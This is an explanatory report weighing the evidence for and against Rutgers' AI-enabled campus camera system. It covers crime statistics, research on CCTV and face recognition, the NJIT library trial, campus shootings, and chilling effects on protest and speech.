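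California State University has a procedure that lets staff unions check a camera without the university publishing a map. If a union believes that a camera covers a private area, it can ask for one of its representatives to see the camera's view on a monitor at the campus police station. The union can then request a change in writing, and a vice president must respond within 14 business days. The representative may share the details only with people the camera films.

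That procedure covers only where a camera points, but Rutgers could use a similar one for software. A student and a faculty representative could check the settings with an administrator to confirm how many cameras had face recognition or appearance search turned on.

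## Effects on crime and on behavior

Security cameras modestly reduce some kinds of crime, especially in parking lots, and often help police solve crimes. Researchers know much less about what face recognition or appearance search adds. No study appears to have separated the effect of such software from that of ordinary cameras on a university campus.

### The case for the system

The system's clearest potential benefit is faster video searches. Suppose a student leaves a dormitory at 11 p.m. on a freezing night and doesn't come back. If 40 cameras cover the nearby paths and an officer has to check three hours of video from each, watching all 120 hours would take 15 hours at eight times normal speed. Appearance search could narrow the video to a few dozen clips in minutes. Some would show the wrong person, but in a search like this an officer would need only a few seconds to rule each one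 out.

Video also helps detectives. Matthew Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, studied 251,195 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had footage in 45 percent of cases and found it useful in 29 percent. Police were more likely to solve most types of crime when they had useful footage. Footage was less often available when nobody knew the time of the crime, as often happens when a student finds a laptop missing after several hours. Searchable video should help most in such cases.

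Software also lets a small staff cover a large campus. At Michigan State, one employee is responsible for watching the entire campus, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Using AI on Campuses* (2025).

Cameras may deter people who expect the police to identify them, but they didn't deter an intruder at Clothier Hall, a Rutgers dormitory, in fall 2024. New Jersey 101.5's *Incidents reported in dorms and off-campus residence* describes two attempted burglaries there within half an hour. A Rutgers spokeswoman said all residence halls had cameras and access control. The police had a description of the intruder's clothes, including a black hooded sweatshirt and a black bandana, which an officer could have used in an appearance search.

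### Whether crime at Rutgers is falling

In the letter that anntomokorosen reprinted, Bergen argued that the system "was not a response to a threat" because campus crime had been falling "by the university's own numbers." Bergen didn't specify which campus, period or type of crime.

The table gives three years of on-campus counts, in order, for each part of Rutgers. The counts come from reports that the federal Clery Act requires universities to publish every year. The Rutgers University sources are *Safety Matters* (2024) for New Brunswick, the matching table for Newark, *2022-2024 Crime Statistics* for Camden, and *Safety Matters* (2023) for the health sciences division.

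| Offense | New Brunswick, 2021–2023 | Newark, 2021–2023 | Camden, 2022–2024 | Health sciences, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 17, 16, 14 | 2, 4, 2 | 5, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 3 |
| Fondling | 9, 17, 9 | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Robbery | 3, 7, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Aggravated assault | 10, 9, 5 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 7, 6, 1 |
| Burglary | 36, 15, 24 | 0, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 10 |
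| Motor vehicle theft | 3, 6, 6 | 0, 7, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Arson | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Total | 79, 70, 60 | 4, 19, 9 | 8, 9, 7 | 17, 12, 18 |

Bergen's claim fits New Brunswick, where these offenses fell by 24 percent from 2021 to 2023, but not the other columns, which show no steady fall. Bergen may have had newer figures, because universities must publish a new report by October 1 each year.

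The trend in New Brunswick depends on the starting year. The campus had only 43 of these offenses in 2020, according to Rutgers University's earlier figures, but the pandemic had sent many students home. The fall since 2021 could also be due to chance, which would produce a change at least that large about one time in eight if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The trend also depends on which offenses are counted. Reports of domestic violence on the New Brunswick campus rose from 24 in 2021 to 63 in 2023, and reports of stalking rose from 10 to 13. The Clery tables list these offenses separately, and some of the incidents may also appear in the assault counts. Car thefts on the streets beside the Newark campus rose from 14 to 28.

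The annual counts also leave out much of what campus cameras record. They exclude theft and simple assault unless the offense was a hate crime, according to The Harvard Crimson (2025). Rutgers University's *Daily Crime and Fire Safety Log* (2026) does include thefts, and its first entry for June was a theft from a building. But neither the annual counts nor the log covers most of the off-campus houses where students live.

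More reports don't always mean more crime. At Rowan University, also in New Jersey, reported crimes on the Glassboro campus fell from 209 in 2022 to 116 in 2023, then rose to 163 in 2024, according to The Whit's *Rowan releases Clery report for 2025-26 academic year*. Rowan's interim police chief said the rise might reflect higher enrollment, more campus housing and efforts to encourage people to report crimes. Domestic violence reports at Rutgers could have risen for similar reasons.

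The Rutgers figures all end before most of the spending, so they cannot show whether the Avigilon system works. Falling crime does not prove that the purchase was unnecessary, because a university still has to replace broken cameras, and faster searches could be useful even on a safe campus. But if Rutgers justified the system by citing a growing threat, the crime counts for its largest campus would not support that claim.

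### Research on ordinary cameras

The best summary of the research is *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), in which Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 evaluations from four decades. Each evaluation measured crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area that got them and in a similar area without them.

| Setting or type of crime | Change relative to comparison areas |
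|---|---|
| All crime, all settings | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 12% lower |
| Drug crime | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | No significant change |

Cameras worked better when someone actively watched them and when the owner combined them with several other measures, such as better lighting or more guards. Rutgers doesn't promise that anyone will watch its cameras live, so they may be less effective.

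Cameras may affect crime on a campus differently than they do on average. Dormitories already have locked doors, and many thefts happen indoors among people with a right to be there. Liedka, Meehan and Lauer (2019), in *CCTV and Campus Crime*, found little evidence that cameras reduce crime on American campuses. That doesn't rule out a small benefit, since campuses may install cameras because they have more crime, which would make the cameras look less effective than they are.

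Rutgers would struggle to detect an effect of average size in its annual counts. A 13 percent reduction from New Brunswick's 60 offenses would be about eight fewer a year, while chance often moves a count of that size up or down by 15. The new software's effect could be even smaller, because Piza and colleagues compared cameras with no cameras, and Rutgers already had thousands.

### What the software might add

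*The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza et al., 2015) reports suggestive evidence from an experiment in Newark. The researchers randomly divided 38 areas that already had police cameras into two groups. In one group, an extra operator watched the cameras, and two patrol cars responded only to what the operator saw. Violent crime and disorder fell in those areas compared with the others.

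Video analytics could do part of the extra operator's job by flagging events that deserve attention, but the Newark experiment also used patrol cars, which software can't replace. If Rutgers buys the software without assigning officers to respond to its alerts, the Newark result gives little reason to expect less crime.

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024) studied 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found larger reductions in serious violence, including homicide, where the police had adopted face recognition. This finding is more relevant to detectives searching photographs after a crime than to live cameras at a dormitory. Police forces that adopt face recognition may also be improving in other ways, and the effects are hard to separate even with a careful comparison.

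The drop in crime that London's Metropolitan Police reported during the Croydon pilot could likewise reflect the extra officers as well as the software.

Police in New Jersey are adopting AI without waiting for better evidence. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) describes a growing network of AI cameras that track pedestrians and drivers in Trenton.

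Because Rutgers is upgrading in phases, it could run a better test by choosing at random which buildings get appearance search first, then comparing thefts there with thefts in buildings that are still waiting. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13 percent reduction, it would need roughly 870 thefts in the waiting group alone, which could take years. It could learn sooner whether the software helps investigators, by comparing how long they take to find useful video and how many cases they solve with and without it. Those measures would matter more because the software's main advantage is speed.

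### The library trial at NJIT

The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), next to Rutgers' Newark campus, tried face recognition in its library in 2015. Robert Gjini, who managed NJIT's security systems, and Ann Hoang, who ran the library, wrote in *Facial Recognition at the NJIT Library* (2019) that the library had more reported crime than any other part of campus. Thieves took laptops and phones from the building, which was open to the public for long hours.

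Panasonic donated a system with a list price of $80,000, and NJIT spent $10,000 on lighting for it. High-resolution cameras filmed people entering and leaving, and the software compared their faces with photographs of people banned from campus. Screens near the cameras showed visitors that they were on video.

Gjini and Hoang report 15 thefts in 2014–2015 and 5 in 2015–2019. Annual thefts fell by more than 90 percent if the second figure is a total for the whole period, or by two-thirds if it is an annual figure. Either drop would be large, but several things besides face recognition could explain it.

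- NJIT had increased patrols, and it added lighting and better cameras.
- The screens could have discouraged thieves even if the face recognition software had been off.
- The trial followed an unusually bad year. Theft tends to fall after a bad year even if nobody does anything, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean.
- Students may have become more careful with their laptops after hearing about the thefts.

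The software's design also limits how much of any reduction in theft can be credited to it. It could raise an alert only about someone on the banned list, so it could not recognize a thief who had never been caught. Gjini and Hoang list false alerts and the list's photographs among the challenges. They don't report how many correct alerts the system produced or whether any of them prevented a theft.

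A comparison building would have helped. Researchers can estimate the effect as:

relative change = (thefts after ÷ thefts before, with cameras) ÷ (thefts after ÷ thefts before, without cameras)

Suppose annual thefts fell from 15 to 5 in the library, which had the system, and from 12 to 4 in a student center without it. The ratio of the two changes is (5/15) ÷ (4/12) = 1, which means the system made no difference. If thefts in the student center had stayed at 12, the ratio would be 0.33, a two-thirds reduction. Even then, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the software, lighting, screens and patrols. To isolate the effect of face recognition, NJIT would have needed a similar building with the same lighting, screens and patrols but without the software.

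To reduce bicycle thefts on their campus, researchers at Newcastle University in England put signs with a picture of staring eyes above the racks at three locations and compared thefts there with thefts elsewhere on campus (Nettle, Nott and Bateson, 2012, *"Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You"*). Over the next year, thefts fell by 62 percent at those locations but rose by 65 percent on the rest of the campus, so the signs seem to have worked partly by sending thieves elsewhere. The researchers would have missed this if they had counted only the thefts beside the signs, as NJIT counted only those in its library.

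A university could easily credit new cameras for a fall in crime that they didn't cause. At Harvard, reports of violent crime fell by 52 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to The Harvard Crimson. *Let's Talk About Surveillance* (Rizvi, 2026) notes that Harvard installed 30 cameras in Harvard Yard in spring 2025. If it had installed them a year earlier, they would have appeared to reduce crime.

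### Shootings at Brown and Michigan State

A gunman attacked Brown University on December 13, 2025. GoLocalProv's *ACLU Calls on Brown to Reject Sharing Video* reports that he killed two people and injured nine others. Cameras did not prevent the attack, and the part of the building where it happened had few of them. The police published video of a suspect walking nearby, but they did not know his name and at first detained the wrong man.

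The breakthrough came when a witness who had met the gunman before the shooting described a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Investigators then traced the car with license plate readers. They found the gunman dead in New Hampshire five days after the shooting, but by then he had also killed an MIT professor.

Plate readers helped once a person had told the police which car to look for. Appearance search might have helped earlier by tracing the gunman's route across Brown's cameras, if they had filmed him clearly. Face recognition would have helped identify him only if the police had searched a collection that included his photograph. A collection of current students' photographs would not have included him, because he had left Brown more than 20 years earlier.

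In August 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum, a police research group, published a review of the response to the Brown University shooting. The review recommended that Providence keep its 60 plate readers and that Brown join the city's Real Time Crime Center, according to *Statement Regarding Review of the Response to Brown University Shooting* (Chakoian, 2026). According to the ACLU of Rhode Island, the center combines video from city cameras and from private cameras whose owners agree to share it. Brown said it was willing to share footage under conditions it would set in an agreement with the police.

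The ACLU of Rhode Island opposes both recommendations. Chakoian points out that the state has no law on this equipment, so the police can change their own policy overnight. The shooting is good evidence that plate readers can help find a fleeing suspect, but weaker evidence for a permanent video link, because a university can send footage to the police during an emergency without one. The link would save time, though, and the gunman killed again two days after the first attack.

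Michigan State has had a similar debate. The university had already announced its nearly $10 million surveillance system when a gunman killed three students there in February 2023, and in the following weeks it promoted the project as a way to help students feel safe. The State News' *After shooting, MSU promised safety. It delivered surveillance* quotes several experts who doubted that the system would prevent another attack. Conor Healy, who researches security systems, said people planning a mass shooting usually don't care about being recorded. Odis Johnson Jr., a professor at Johns Hopkins University, said more cameras could at best help track a shooter.

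Tracking a shooter is still a major benefit, but police did not need AI to do it at Michigan State. On the night of the attack, they published a clear picture from a campus camera, and a caller's tip led them to the gunman within about 20 minutes.

The new system can also lock doors remotely, which might protect people after an attack begins. Avigilon sells gun detection, which could give a warning if the attacker carries a weapon openly in front of a suitable camera. Healy was skeptical of microphones that detect gunshots, because people report a public shooting so quickly that "you gain a couple seconds." A camera alert before the first shot would be more valuable, but cameras would not detect a gun hidden in a bag.

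### Speech, protest and study

Critics fear that cameras discourage lawful behavior, which lawyers call a chilling effect, as well as crime. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told The State News that students might avoid a demonstration for fear that the university could later use the data against them.

Experiments support the idea that people behave better when they feel watched. In *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (2019), Dear, Dutton and Fox combined the results of 15 experiments that used pictures of eyes and found a 35 percent lower risk of antisocial behavior, such as littering, when the pictures were present. The acts studied were mostly minor, and people may grow used to a picture they see every day.

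The evidence on speech comes mainly from the internet. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared page views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Views fell by about 20 percent. Reading an encyclopedia article is legal, so many of the people who stopped probably had nothing to hide.

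Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) describes an experiment with 255 people, some of whom were first reminded that the government might monitor their online activity. All the participants then read about U.S. airstrikes and said how willing they would be to give their opinion of the strikes on Facebook. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them, but mainly if they believed that surveillance was justified, so a surveillance system can discourage speech even among people who support it.

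In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 58 percent of high school students whose schools monitored their devices said they didn't share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring. The survey relied on students' own accounts and did not compare their behavior with that of unmonitored students.

These results apply only partly to Rutgers. A search history can reveal a person's private interests, whereas someone at a protest has already chosen to appear in public. Ordinary cameras also add little at a demonstration where hundreds of people are holding phones. Face recognition would add more because it could identify people in a crowd when nobody has time to examine each face.

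The closest evidence on face recognition and protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared local governments' purchases of the technology with later unrest and found that increased purchases suppressed protest. Chinese protesters risk prison, so the effect on an American campus should be much smaller for most students. It may be larger for international students, who could lose their visas. Ferguson told the Pulitzer Center that video analytics and plate readers would make it easy for immigration officers to target students.

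Activists disagree about how strongly surveillance will deter them. Eli Folts, an environmental activist at Michigan State, worried that it was intimidating students into "general apathy and ignorance." Jesse Estrada White, from the same movement, told The State News that students would keep protesting and that the system itself was worth protesting. At Harvard, Rizvi was surprised by how little students discussed the new cameras. Students may not have minded the cameras or known about them.

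There is less research on whether cameras affect studying. In *Big Brother*, Kiley Seymour and colleagues (2024) tested 54 people and found that those who knew they were on camera became aware of faces more quickly. The researchers took this as a sign that surveillance affects perception without people realizing it. They did not test whether anyone learned less, so the study offers little evidence about how cameras affect a student reading in a library.

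Johnson's research on more than 6,000 American high school students links heavy surveillance to larger racial gaps in punishment, and Johnson expects similar gaps at universities. Schools that install many cameras may also have stricter staff and more violence, so the cameras' own effect is hard to isolate. The risk at a university would depend on whether staff use video to look for minor misconduct, so there would be less reason to expect the same result at Rutgers if it used its cameras only to investigate serious crimes.

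Any chilling effect from the new software at Rutgers probably began with NJ.com's article. Researchers could now ask students whether they have avoided a protest, a speaker or a building because of the cameras. To separate the software's effect from general anxiety about politics, they would need to ask the same questions at a similar university that doesn't have the software. Counting people at demonstrations would not be enough, because turnout can be large even if the people with the most to lose stay away.
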